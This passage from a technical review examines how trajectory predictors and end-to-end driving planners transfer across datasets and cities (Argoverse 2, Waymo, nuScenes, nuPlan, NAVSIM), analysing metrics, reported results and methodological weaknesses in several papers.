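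Maps need similar treatment. Waymo's lane segments are longer than those of Argoverse 2, so even an ordinary street may contain lane shapes that were absent from a network's training data. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) fit a simple curve to each segment, halving the segment until the curve fits to within 0.1 metres. They also remove lane boundaries and junction labels, which are wholly or partly missing from Waymo. This hardly changed the scores of two existing models on Argoverse 2.

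### What the error measures count

minADE and minFDE count only the closest of a model's K forecasts. Brier-minFDE adds (1 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the probability the model gave that forecast. Benchmarks average these three measures over all scored road users. The miss rate is the share of road users whose minFDE exceeds 2 metres, so an error of 3 metres counts the same as one of 30.

With K = 1, the metric (written minADE₁) scores only the most probable forecast. A planner that brakes in response to that forecast doesn't benefit from an accurate one that the model rated improbable, so a report should give scores for K = 1 as well as the usual K = 6.

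Brier-minFDE combines minFDE, the endpoint error of a predictor's best forecast, with a penalty for giving that forecast a low probability. Feng and colleagues report both metrics, so the penalty can be found by subtraction. When trained and tested on Argoverse 2, the predictors MTR and AutoBot have almost the same minFDE (1.68 and 1.70), but their brier-minFDEs are 2.08 and 2.51. AutoBot found good paths but assigned them too little probability: its average penalty is 0.81, whereas giving all six forecasts equal probability would have produced a penalty of (1 − 1/6)², or 0.69.

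### Three predictors on three datasets

Feng and colleagues tested MTR, which has 60.1 million parameters, Wayformer with 16.5 million and AutoBot with 1.5 million. MTR's transfer matrix appeared earlier.

The next table gives the target-referenced gap in brier-minFDE for all three models. The last column is from a test where every training set had 30,000 samples.

| Transfer | MTR | Wayformer | AutoBot | AutoBot, equal sizes |
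|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes to Waymo | 5.25 | 5.06 | 4.42 | 3.66 |
| nuScenes to Argoverse 2 | 2.42 | 2.30 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| Argoverse 2 to Waymo | 2.55 | 2.70 | 1.96 | 1.85 |
| Argoverse 2 to nuScenes | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| Waymo to Argoverse 2 | 1.55 | 1.22 | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.04 |

Waymo is the best source for all three models, followed by Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes. The smallest model has the smallest gaps on Argoverse 2 and Waymo but not on nuScenes, so a larger network is not consistently better or worse at transfer.

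The pattern is similar for pedestrians, whose trajectories AutoBot predicted in a separate test without nuScenes. The gap was 0.48 from Argoverse 2 to Waymo and 0.27 from Waymo to Argoverse 2. Both are much smaller than for vehicles, as expected, since pedestrians travel much less far than cars in the same time.

### Size against variety

Feng and colleagues rightly conclude from the equal-size test that Waymo's advantage doesn't come from size alone, but size accounts for much of it. On nuScenes, AutoBot's error was 0.62 lower after training on all of Waymo than after training on all of Argoverse 2. When the training sets were equal in size, the difference was 0.25. On Argoverse 2, Waymo's lead over nuScenes as a training set shrank from 1.25 to 0.44. Equalizing the sizes therefore removed about 60% of the lead in each case. Waymo's higher share of turns and hard-to-extrapolate trajectories,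 described earlier, may explain the rest.

A large training set helps little if its scenes are too simple. The same researchers trained AutoBot on 30,000 synthetic scenarios, close to the 32,000 trajectories in the nuScenes training set. Its brier-minFDE on nuScenes was 14.35, compared with 3.55 after training on nuScenes and 3.56 after training on both.

Pooling the three real datasets for training helped the two larger models more than the smallest one. On nuScenes, Wayformer's error fell by 0.74, MTR's by 0.59 and AutoBot's by 0.29. On Argoverse 2, Wayformer improved from 2.38 to 2.12 and MTR from 2.08 to 1.99, while AutoBot worsened from 2.51 to 2.54. On Waymo, which supplied about 90% of the pooled samples, no model improved by more than 0.01. None of these results is zero-shot, because the pool always included the test dataset's training set.

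Pretraining can also improve predictions without additional recordings. *Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning And Adaptive Prompting* (2025) first trains a network to reconstruct hidden pieces of tracks and lanes. In cross-dataset tests, this lowered brier-minFDE by 11.8% compared with the same network without pretraining.

### Changing only the city

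Datasets can still differ in labelling and tracking after careful harmonisation. To exclude these differences, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each of three nuPlan cities, which share one fleet and one labelling process. The table shows the brier-minFDE scores.

| Trained on | Pittsburgh | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
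| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The Singapore-trained model had the worst average, which the researchers expected because cars there drive on the left. But the side of the road can't fully explain the differences between cities. The Boston-trained model trailed the local one by 1.7 in Pittsburgh, where cars also drive on the right, and by only 1.3 in Singapore. The Pittsburgh-trained model trailed the local one by just 0.5 in Boston. A change of city alone can therefore hurt performance as much as some changes of dataset.

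### A second protocol and the opposite finding

Yao and colleagues used only Argoverse 2 and Waymo. They kept Argoverse 2's five-second history, which left 4.1 seconds to predict in Waymo's 9.1-second scenarios. From each Waymo scene they took the first road user on the prediction list that was visible throughout and wasn't the recording car.

They compared two existing predictors, QCNet and Forecast-MAE, with their own model, EP ("Everything Polynomial"). EP describes each track and lane by the coefficients of a smooth curve instead of a list of points. These few coefficients can't reproduce the jitter in a dataset's tracks, so the network is less likely to learn from it. The curves lose little real motion. Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, fitted them to eight-second vehicle tracks from Waymo with average errors of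 3.7 centimetres along the direction of travel and 1.6 centimetres across it.

EP comes in two main versions. EP-F concentrates on the road user that the benchmark scores, as Forecast-MAE does, while EP-Q learns equally from all road users in the scene, as QCNet does. Both have about 0.35 million parameters, compared with 1.9 million for Forecast-MAE and 7.6 million for QCNet.

In the 2024 experiments, the ranking of four models trained on Argoverse 2 changed completely when they were tested on Waymo. EP-Q had the highest minADE₁ on Argoverse 2 (1.161 metres) and the lowest on Waymo (1.139), while QCNet's rose from 0.902 to 1.315. Model size alone didn't explain EP's advantage. When Yao and colleagues shrank QCNet to 0.41 million parameters, EP still had lower minADE₆ and minFDE₆ on Waymo.

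QCNet also lost less accuracy on the unseen dataset when it learned from all road users. Its minFDE₁ rose by 1.07 metres between Argoverse 2 and Waymo, compared with 1.80 metres otherwise. Mirroring every scene, another common way to extend the training data, lowered EP-F's minADE₁ on its home dataset from 1.08 to 1.06 but raised it on Waymo from 1.32 to 1.35. These changes are small, but a developer who looked only at the home dataset would have kept the mirroring.

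EP-Q's almost perfect transfer also depends on the measure. Its minFDE₆ was 25% worse on Waymo (1.150) than on Argoverse 2 (0.922).

In the 2025 study, Yao and colleagues reversed the direction, training on Waymo and testing on Argoverse 2. They expected this to improve transfer because Waymo supplied 472,000 samples, against 200,000 from Argoverse 2. Instead, EP-Q's minADE₁ rose from 0.821 metres on Waymo to 1.464 on Argoverse 2, an increase of 78.3%. They suggest that Waymo's prediction task may have become too easy and that its tracks may be too clean to prepare a model for noisier ones.

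### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference. Feng and colleagues ranked sources by comparing models on the same target. Yao and colleagues used the source-referenced gap, which includes the difference in difficulty between the datasets. The table shows EP-Q's minADE₁, in metres, against both references.

| Transfer | Score on target | Score at home | Change from home | Target-trained EP-Q | Target-referenced gap |
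|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 to Waymo | 1.139 | 1.161 | −0.022 | 0.821 | 0.318 |
| Waymo to Argoverse 2 | 1.464 | 0.821 | +0.643 | 1.161 | 0.303 |

EP-Q's error on an unseen dataset exceeds that of a model trained on that dataset by about the same amount in both transfer directions. Comparing it instead with EP-Q's error on the dataset it was trained on hides this gap in one direction and doubles it in the other, because that baseline differs by 0.340 metres between the two datasets.

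The other models can be compared on minFDE₆, for which the two papers give enough figures to calculate target-referenced gaps.

| Model | Argoverse 2 to Waymo | Waymo to Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.320 | 0.511 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.708 | 0.577 |
| EP-F | 0.554 | 0.468 |
| EP-Q | 0.348 | 0.274 |

Three of the four models have a smaller gap when Waymo is the source, as in the tests by Feng and colleagues. The exception is QCNet. It ran out of memory on Waymo's larger maps, so the researchers limited it to the 50 road users and 80 map elements nearest the recording car, which may have weakened it as a source model.

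But these gaps don't prove that Waymo is the better source. The Argoverse 2 models learned to predict six seconds, while the Waymo models learned to predict only the 4.1 seconds used for evaluation. This may handicap the Argoverse 2 models both as transferred models and as references, which would make Waymo look better as a source. There is also no third dataset on which to compare the two sources directly. The results are compatible with Waymo being a somewhat better, somewhat worse or equally good source.

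The first hypothesis, that the Waymo task became too easy, has partial support. Yao notes that the makers of the Waymo dataset preferred to score road users who depart from a straight line or constant speed. The official prediction starts after 1.1 seconds, and starting it after 5 seconds can move the difficult manoeuvre into the history, so the model receives it as input and doesn't have to predict it.

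Yao and colleagues checked this by dividing each road user's actual displacement over 4.1 seconds by the distance it would have covered at its initial speed. A car that holds its speed and direction gets (1, 0), with forward movement first and sideways movement second. A car that starts at 10 metres per second and ends up 30.75 metres ahead and 4.1 metres to the left gets (0.75, 0.1). The values spread more widely when the prediction started after 1.1 seconds than after 5 seconds, so the later start did make Waymo easier. The check doesn't compare Waymo with Argoverse 2 or show that easier training tasks caused the poor transfer.

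Feng and colleagues' protocol alters the Waymo data less. Their eight-second windows start the prediction at most 2 seconds later than Waymo intended, compared with up to 3.9 seconds in the other study. This may be why Waymo remained a difficult test dataset in their experiments.

Yao provides measurements relevant to the second hypothesis. The best-fitting curves missed eight-second vehicle tracks by an average of 9.3 centimetres along the direction of travel in Argoverse 2 and 3.7 in Waymo. These errors are too small to account directly for a loss of 64 centimetres, but they could distort a model's estimate of speed. If two positions 0.1 seconds apart are off by 5 centimetres relative to each other, the apparent speed is wrong by 0.5 metres per second, which adds up to about 2 metres over 4.1 seconds. It is still conjecture that a Waymo-trained network makes this mistake on Argoverse 2.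 The fit error also includes real motion that the curve can't follow, so it isn't a pure measure of noise.

Controlled experiments could test both ideas. A researcher could train one model on Waymo with predictions starting after 1.1 seconds and another with predictions starting after 5 seconds, give both the same lengths of history and future, and test them on Argoverse 2. Adding realistic noise to Waymo's tracks before training would test the other idea.

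The choice of a five-second history probably determined the most striking result. With the official start, Waymo would have been a harder test, and EP-Q's change of −0.022 would probably have been a clear loss. A tester should therefore repeat a transfer test with at least two reasonable choices of history and horizon. Comparing the constant-velocity error for each choice shows how much the difficulty has changed.

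### Weak references and simple baselines

Other tests of models trained on Argoverse 2 show how easily a comparison can mislead. *COTTA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested QCNet on vehicles from two South Korean cities, predicting 4 seconds of motion from 2 seconds of history. It used the published weights, which require 5 seconds of history, and doesn't explain how it handled the difference.

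| QCNet | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot from Argoverse 2 | 0.767 | 1.460 |
| Trained only on the Korean data | 0.540 | 2.720 |
| Pretrained, then all layers tuned on the Korean data | 0.205 | 0.721 |
| Pretrained, then only the decoder tuned | 0.182 | 0.444 |

The zero-shot model's minFDE is 1.26 metres lower than that of the target-trained model. But the target-trained model is a very weak reference, since tuning a pretrained QCNet on the same Korean data cut the error to 0.444 metres. The zero-shot model's error is more than three times that.

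*CAMNet* (2025) uses the position messages that connected vehicles broadcast by radio, without a detailed map. Several predictors trained on Argoverse 2 predicted these tracks less accurately than a simple baseline that assumes constant velocity. The paper's own model beat the baseline only after tuning on the new data. Without this baseline, a reader could have mistaken the best zero-shot network for a useful predictor.

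Roundabouts are another hard case. In *STEP* (2025), models trained on Argoverse 2 did substantially worse on rounD, a dataset of drone recordings of German roundabouts, than models trained on rounD itself. FJMP and Wayformer performed comparably on Argoverse 2, but FJMP generalised to rounD much worse than Wayformer did.

### A predictor with built-in vehicle motion

Cars obey the same mechanics everywhere, so building mechanics into a predictor might help it transfer. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, use the bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel:

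ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = v tan δ / L, v̇ = a

Here x and y are the position, v the speed, θ the heading, δ the steering angle, L the distance between the axles and a the acceleration. A small network estimates the rates of turning and acceleration, and a solver adds them up into six rough paths. Further layers combine these paths with information about the surroundings to produce the final path, so it need not satisfy the equations exactly.

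The second component is meant to remove local detail from the map. During training, the network replaces half of its internal map features with random numbers and learns to make the same prediction as it did with the originals. The other half should then hold what is useful in any city.

The researchers ran two zero-shot tests with about 2 seconds of history and 6 of future, and averaged the results over three seeds. In the first, they trained on only the Pittsburgh scenes from nuPlan and tested on nuScenes, because both datasets include scenes from Boston and Singapore. In the second, they trained on a tenth of Waymo and tested on nuPlan. The table compares the model with Wayformer, which had the lowest minADE and minFDE of the eight rival methods in both tests.

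| Test | Model | minADE₆ | minFDE₆ | brier-minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan to nuScenes | Physics-guided | 0.897 | 2.205 | 2.857 | 39.8% |
| nuPlan to nuScenes | Wayformer | 1.036 | 2.621 | 3.299 | 46.9% |
| Waymo to nuPlan | Physics-guided | 0.720 | 1.951 | 2.562 | 31.5% |
| Waymo to nuPlan | Wayformer | 0.745 | 2.034 | 2.635 | 31.7% |

The advantage is clear in the first test but slight in the second. Zong and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on the target dataset, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

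The nuScenes test also seems very small. The model predicts only the recording car's path, and every miss rate in the paper's ablation is a multiple of 1/150, which suggests one prediction in each of 150 scenes. A seven-point lead in miss rate would then be a difference of about 11 scenes per run. The nuPlan test is better evidence because it uses 20,756 scenes, but the advantage there is smaller.

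The first test may not be strictly zero-shot, because in the same ablation the researchers used nuScenes results to choose among five values for the share of protected map features and several weights for the training loss. The full model's minADE₆ is 0.853 in the ablation but 0.897 in the main comparison. This difference of 0.044 is almost a third of the lead over Wayformer. Removing both components raised the error to 1.484, well above Wayformer's, so the ablation measures their benefit against a weak baseline.

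### Predicting transfer from dataset similarity

Testing every source dataset on every target takes a lot of work, so a quicker way to estimate the results would help developers choose training data. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) looked for such a method in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, using 24 datasets recorded by cars, drones and fixed cameras.

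They trained one network on all 24 to compress each road user's track and surroundings into 32 numbers, from which it had to reconstruct the past and predict the future. They then summarised each dataset by the mean μ and covariance Σ of these numbers. To compare a target T with a source S, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two normal distributions:

D(T‖S) = ½ [tr(Σ_S⁻¹ Σ_T) + (μ_S − μ_T)ᵀ Σ_S⁻¹ (μ_S − μ_T) − 32 + ln(det Σ_S / det Σ_T)]

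The divergence is low if the source dataset covers the region where the target dataset lies. Like transfer, it depends on which dataset is the source and which is the target. For example, if two one-dimensional datasets both have a mean of 0 but have standard deviations of 1 and 3, the divergence is 0.65 when the narrow dataset is the target and 2.90 when the wide one is. In the study, it is 358 with Waymo as the source and nuScenes as the target, but 36,602 in the other direction. This agrees with the asymmetry that Feng and colleagues measured.

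To check the estimate, the researchers trained a reduced QCNet with 1.35 million parameters on each dataset and tested it without tuning on all the others, for a total of 552 transfers. The rank correlation between divergence and minADE₆ over 3 seconds was 0.811 (95% interval 0.782 to 0.840). Comparing average speeds instead of using divergence gave a correlation of 0.624.

Part of this correlation may reflect how hard each target is, because it uses the raw error rather than the gap to a model trained on the target. It also includes many easy distinctions, such as between motorways and pedestrian squares. Choosing a source for a given target is a stricter test, because all candidates are then tested on the same data.

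| Rule for choosing the source | Average rank among 23 sources | Among the best three | Extra error compared with the best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest KL divergence | 3.0 | 83.3% | 21% |
| Closest average speed | 6.3 | 37.5% | 70% |
| Largest dataset | 9.1 | 20.8% | 243% |
| Random | 11.9 | 13.2% | 667% |

Five of the 24 targets are small pedestrian recordings that closely resemble one another, which makes it easy to choose a source for them. Even if the divergence rule succeeded on all five, it also succeeded on 15 of the other 19. The poor result for the largest dataset adds to the evidence that size alone is a bad guide. This result is consistent with Waymo's strength as a source for city traffic, which Westny and colleagues also observed, because the targets here include motorways and pedestrian areas.

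These results have several limits. The researchers chose the settings for estimating the covariance using the same correlation they later reported, although the best and chosen settings differed by only 0.006. The network had also trained on every dataset in the comparison. A second version, trained without Waymo and two other datasets, again placed those three near similar neighbours, but the divergences changed greatly. Between nuScenes and Waymo, they fell from 358 to 134 and from 36,602 to 968. Only the ranking of the divergences is therefore useful, and the paper reports no correlation with transfer for this version. The 3-second prediction horizon is also at most half the usual length, and a source dataset that works well over 3 seconds may be a poor choice for 8.

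The method also needs recorded tracks from the target. If a developer uses them to choose the training data, the later test on that target is no longer zero-shot, because information about the target has influenced the design. To keep the test zero-shot, the developer can compute the divergence from one set of recordings in the new region and test on a different dataset from a region that was not used to choose the training data.

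## Driving planners in an unseen city or vehicle

Unlike a trajectory predictor, a planner controls the car, so its output affects its next input. A planner can therefore score well against recorded paths and still fail when it drives the car.

One reason is that errors can compound. Suppose a planner makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 time steps on familiar inputs, and each error leaves the car in an unfamiliar situation where the planner keeps making errors. Over 150 steps (15 seconds at ten steps per second), a test that returns the car to the recorded path after every step would count 0.15 errors on average. If nothing returns the car to the path, the expected number is up to

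0.001 × (150 + 149 + … + 1) = 11.3

A planner that recovers from its mistakes does much better than this worst case, but recovery can only be tested when the car follows the planner's output.

Path error can also be a poor guide to safety. If the human driver passed a parked van and the planner waits behind it, the path error may exceed 10 metres even though waiting was safe. A path half a metre closer to the van than the recorded one has a small error even if it clips the van.

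### From path error to closed-loop simulation

Planning tests differ in what moves the car and whether other road users respond to it.

| Test | What moves the car | Other road users | How often the planner plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | The recording | Follow the recording | At every test frame |
| NAVSIM, original form | The plan, for four seconds | Follow the recording | Once per scene |
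| Non-reactive closed-loop | The plan | Follow the recording | Repeatedly |
| Reactive closed-loop | The plan | Respond to the car | Repeatedly |

NAVSIM grades each plan with the predictive driver model score (PDMS):

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays in the drivable area, EP how much progress it makes, TTC whether it keeps enough time to avoid a collision, and C how comfortable the ride is. Each ranges from 0 to 1. A plan with 0.8 for progress and 1 for everything else scores 0.92, and a plan that leaves the drivable area scores 0. By this formula, a plan to stand still would score 0.58 if it got 1 for everything except progress. Papers usually multiply the score by 100.

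PDMS catches dangerous plans that a path comparison would miss. But the planner plans only once, so the score can't show how errors compound over repeated decisions. *DriveZero* (2026) therefore calls NAVSIM "pseudo closed-loop" and runs a true closed-loop test, without further training, in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from four driving datasets. These include nuScenes, so the planner may have already seen some of the streets in NAVSIM.

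Open-loop and closed-loop tests can favour different planners. Karnchanachari and colleagues found that learned planners did best in open-loop tests, while a planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for following the car ahead, did best in closed-loop tests. The IDM planner may have had an unfair advantage in the test where other cars reacted to it, because a similar rule controlled those cars.

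A closed-loop score should also be reported with its components. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), two planners drove eight long routes in a simulated town that was new to their driving modules. One completed 85.4% of the distance on average but scored 2.96 out of 100 because of collisions and red-light violations. The other completed 12.7% and scored higher, at 5.98, largely by standing still.

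### Auditing a tenfold rise in path error

In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) report one of the most severe failures of a planner in a new city. They trained LAW, a camera-based planner, on the Boston part of nuScenes, using a Swin Transformer backbone pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Its average path error over three seconds rose from 0.60 metres in Boston to 5.86 metres in Singapore, and its collision rate rose from 0.32% to 6.19%.

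The researchers then replaced the backbone with networks pretrained by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. One method, I-JEPA, hides parts of an image and trains the network to predict their features. With an I-JEPA backbone pretrained on nuScenes, the error was 0.79 metres in Boston and 0.95 in Singapore, so the ratio of Singapore error to Boston error fell from 9.77 to 1.20. In the abstract, the researchers present this as evidence that self-supervised learning can reduce the gap between cities.

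The full results are less favourable. The table gives path errors in metres for some of the backbones. "Frozen" means the backbone's weights stayed fixed while the planner trained.

| Backbone and pretraining | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, labelled ImageNet | 0.60 | 5.86 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes, wide images, frozen | 0.79 | 0.95 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
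| I-JEPA, nuScenes, square images, frozen | 0.61 | 4.05 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Large I-JEPA, ImageNet, fine-tuned | 0.59 | 3.61 | 0.73 | 5.60 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet, fine-tuned | 2.38 | 3.50 | 3.69 | 3.80 |
| Small network, no pretraining | not reported | 3.65 | not reported | 3.81 |
| Large network, no pretraining | not reported | 3.64 | not reported | 0.68 |

The backbone behind the headline result transfers well only from Boston to Singapore. When the planner with this backbone was trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, its error was 3.50 metres, three times that of the Swin version, and its collision rate was 6.53%, compared with 0.62% for the Swin version. Each of the 19 pretrained configurations had an error of at least 3.35 metres in one of the two directions.

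The same backbone also did badly when the planner was trained and tested in Singapore, with an error of 2.50 metres. The Boston-trained version's error in Singapore was 1.55 metres lower, probably because the Singapore training run failed rather than because Boston data is better for training a planner to drive in Singapore.

nuScenes includes both Boston and Singapore, and Naeinian and colleagues describe no step that removed Singapore images from the pretraining data. The backbone had therefore probably trained on unlabelled images of Singapore, possibly including validation scenes. If so, the test isn't zero-shot for the whole planner. This exposure can't explain the result alone, because ten of the twelve nuScenes-pretrained configurations still had errors of 3.50 to 4.10 metres in Singapore. Pretraining the backbone again on only Boston images would show whether the exposure affected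 the result. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* handles a similar problem better, by stating that its backbone trained on every town and that "zero-shot" refers only to the driving module.

Most of the apparent improvement over Swin does not require self-supervised pretraining. Networks trained in Boston from random initial weights had errors of 3.64 to 3.78 metres in Singapore, which is better than Swin and about the same as most of the pretrained networks. When trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, the large network without pretraining had an error of 0.68 metres, while the fine-tuned I-JEPA network of the same size had an error of 5.60 metres.

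A planner can have a ratio near 1 and still perform badly in both cities. One with a fine-tuned DINOv2 backbone had a ratio of 1.03 from Singapore to Boston, close to perfect transfer, but its errors were 3.69 and 3.80 metres. This is an extreme case of the weakness of ratios discussed earlier.

Seven of the 19 configurations had a larger path error when trained in Singapore and tested in Boston than in the reverse direction, although the paper describes Boston to Singapore as consistently harder across backbones. The paper attributes the difference to the change from right-hand to left-hand traffic. Driving on the wrong side also explains the Swin planner's errors poorly, because they already averaged 3.55 metres after one second. Moving that far sideways in that time would take an acceleration of about 7 metres per second squared, close to the limit of a car's tyres. The errors more likely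 came from a wrong estimate of the car's speed.

The reported collision ratio of 0.75 is very uncertain. Every result comes from a single training run, and the Singapore validation set contains 73 drives totaling 0.40 hours. At two samples per second, the collision rates of 0.65% in Boston and 0.49% in Singapore correspond to only about 20 and 14 samples, and several of those may show the same incident.

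The tables are also inconsistent. A supplementary table lists the headline planner's Boston error as 1.38 metres instead of 0.79, which would change the ratio from 1.20 to 0.69. In the same table, the Boston results for square-image I-JEPA are identical to its Singapore results elsewhere, including at every intermediate time step. At least some of these rows probably came from the wrong test.

Other planners lost far less accuracy between the same cities. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, a version of SparseDrive trained in Boston had an error of at most 1.32 metres in three Singapore districts. In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) measured errors in Singapore of 0.904 metres for a small Boston-trained SparseDrive and 1.245 metres for another planner, VAD-T. The evaluation rules differ somewhat, but this is unlikely to explain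 why the 5.86-metre error is more than four times as large. That error therefore looks like a failure of one planner in one run, and is a poor estimate of the usual loss between Boston and Singapore.

### The same study on NAVSIM

Naeinian and colleagues also trained TransFuser, which uses cameras and LiDAR, on each of NAVSIM's four cities. These are the PDMS results with an ordinary supervised image backbone.

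| Trained on | Training hours | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four cities | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

The planner trained on 5.8 hours of Singapore driving scored lowest in Singapore, below the planners trained in cities with right-hand traffic, so the difference in traffic side can't be the main cause of the low scores there. Training on all four cities raised the Singapore score by 19 points over local training and the Pittsburgh score by 23, so the single-city planners evidently had too little data.

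Whether transfer looks harder from Boston to Singapore or the reverse depends on the baseline. The Boston-trained planner scored 31.8 points lower in Singapore than at home, while the Singapore-trained planner scored 4.5 points higher in Boston than at home. Compared with planners trained in the target city, the Boston-trained planner scored 0.5 points higher in Singapore, and the Singapore-trained planner scored 27.8 points lower in Boston.

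The paper also averages each planner's scores over the three cities where it wasn't trained, which makes Boston the best training city at 56.8. But the Boston-trained planner's average includes Las Vegas, where every planner scored highest, while the Las Vegas-trained planner's average leaves that city out. The Las Vegas-trained planner did better than the Boston-trained one in Pittsburgh and Singapore, which were new to both.

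Self-supervised pretraining helped on NAVSIM in one setting, the camera-only Latent TransFuser. A frozen backbone that had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of nuScenes images raised its average score in unseen cities by 2.9 to 5.3 points, depending on the training city. With LiDAR, the same backbone lowered the Singapore-trained planner's average from 48.9 to 33.8. Gains of this size need repeated runs to confirm them, because Latent TransFuser's results varied so much between runs in Poh and colleagues' Pittsburgh experiment.

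The revised June 2026 abstract of *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* is more cautious. It omits the ratios, credits "some" methods pretrained on driving data rather than the approach in general, and reports improvements in several single-city settings rather than all of them. It also no longer says that moving from right-hand to left-hand traffic is particularly hard.

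The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the choice of backbone can greatly change how a planner performs in a new city, and that a good score in the training city doesn't predict which backbone will fail. The experiments don't establish that self-supervised learning solves this problem, or that the best configuration would do as well in a second run. Later papers may still cite the study for the broader claim. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), for example, lists it among works showing that self-supervised representations improve end-to-end driving.

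### RoCA: a library of driving situations

RoCA tries to make planners transfer better by comparing each new scene with a learned library of situations. The library contains 112 groups of 64 entries. Each entry pairs a list of numbers describing a situation with a path that a human driver took. For a new scene with description e, RoCA finds the most similar group and predicts

path = average path of the group + κ(e, B) κ(B)⁻¹ W

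B contains the group's descriptions, W contains its paths minus their average, and κ measures similarity. Paths from the most similar situations influence the prediction most. The formula comes from a Gaussian process, which also gives an uncertainty that is larger when a scene resembles nothing in the group. During training, the ordinary planner also learns to match RoCA's predictions, and it can then run without the library.

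The table separates the zero-shot results from those that use target data. It gives path errors in metres.

| Version | Target information | SparseDrive, Boston to Singapore | SparseDrive, Singapore to Boston | VAD-T, Boston to Singapore | VAD-T, Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | None | 0.904 | 1.014 | 1.245 | 1.157 |
| RoCA during source training | None | 0.791 | 0.886 | 1.178 | 1.006 |
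| RoCA adaptation | Unlabelled images | 0.711 | 0.688 | 1.025 | 0.951 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Recorded paths | 0.544 | 0.671 | 1.193 | 1.105 |
| RoCA adaptation | Recorded paths | 0.492 | 0.511 | 0.946 | 0.890 |

The zero-shot version of RoCA reduced path error in all four comparisons. For SparseDrive, it closed 31% of the gap to ordinary fine-tuning in Singapore and 37% in Boston. The same calculation is not meaningful for VAD-T because fine-tuning on target paths helped less than RoCA did without any target data, which suggests that the fine-tuning procedure was weak.

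The differences in collision rate are much less certain. In Singapore, the zero-shot version lowered SparseDrive's rate from 0.174% to 0.154%. If the test used the same roughly 2,900 Singapore validation samples as Naeinian and colleagues, the difference is less than one sample.

In 2026, Yasarla and colleagues also reported that RoCA reduced the zero-shot path error of ORION, a planner trained in the Bench2Drive simulation, from 0.98 to 0.68 metres on real nuScenes data. On Bench2Drive itself, they reported that RoCA raised the closed-loop score from 77.74 to 80.38. None of these results shows whether RoCA helps a car drive through an unfamiliar city, because the simulator test involves no new city and the city and simulation-to-real tests are open-loop.

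### CityTransfer-Bench: perception fails before the path does

*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well driving models transfer from Singapore to Boston. Its benchmark, CityTransfer-Bench, uses StreamPETR for detection, Cross-View Transformer for bird's-eye-view segmentation, and UniAD for planning.

| Measure in Boston | Trained on both cities | Trained on Singapore | Singapore plus CityGen images |
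|---|---|---|---|
| Detection mAP | 16.45 | 10.18 | 13.06 |
| Segmentation IoU (lower of two thresholds) | 76.01 | 43.47 | 50.84 |
| Planning path error | 0.871 m | 1.045 m | 0.984 m |
| Planning collision rate | 0.373% | 0.442% | 0.350% |

Without Boston training data, detection fell by 38% and segmentation by 43%, while path error rose by only 20%. These percentages come from different models and scales, but they fit a known weakness of open-loop tests on nuScenes. Much of the driving is simple, so a planner can often predict the path well without perceiving the scene accurately. Yasarla and colleagues report that VAD-T's path error was 1.27 metres on the 689 validation samples in which the car must turn, compared with 0.91 metres on the whole set.

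The reference model was trained on 28,130 samples and the Singapore model on 12,435, so part of each gap may come from the amount of data. Qian and colleagues also describe the test set as all Boston scenes and the reference model's training set as the full nuScenes dataset. Unless they kept the usual validation split, the reference model may have been trained on some of its test scenes.

CityGen, the paper's method for reducing the loss, generates training images that look like Boston but keep the lanes and objects of labelled scenes. A vision-language model describes the appearance of unlabelled Boston video, and an image generator uses those descriptions. The method is domain adaptation because it uses Boston images, though it needs no Boston labels. With descriptions of Singapore instead, detection reached 11.24 mAP, so about a third of the detection gain didn't depend on the look of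 Boston. However, path error rose to 1.169 metres, which is higher than with no generated images.

Streets in a new city differ in both appearance and layout. *The Constant Eye* (2026) separates the two by changing the visual style of NAVSIM images while keeping their geometry almost the same. If a planner fails on the restyled images, the road layout can't be the cause.

### NOMAD: training on a map of the new city

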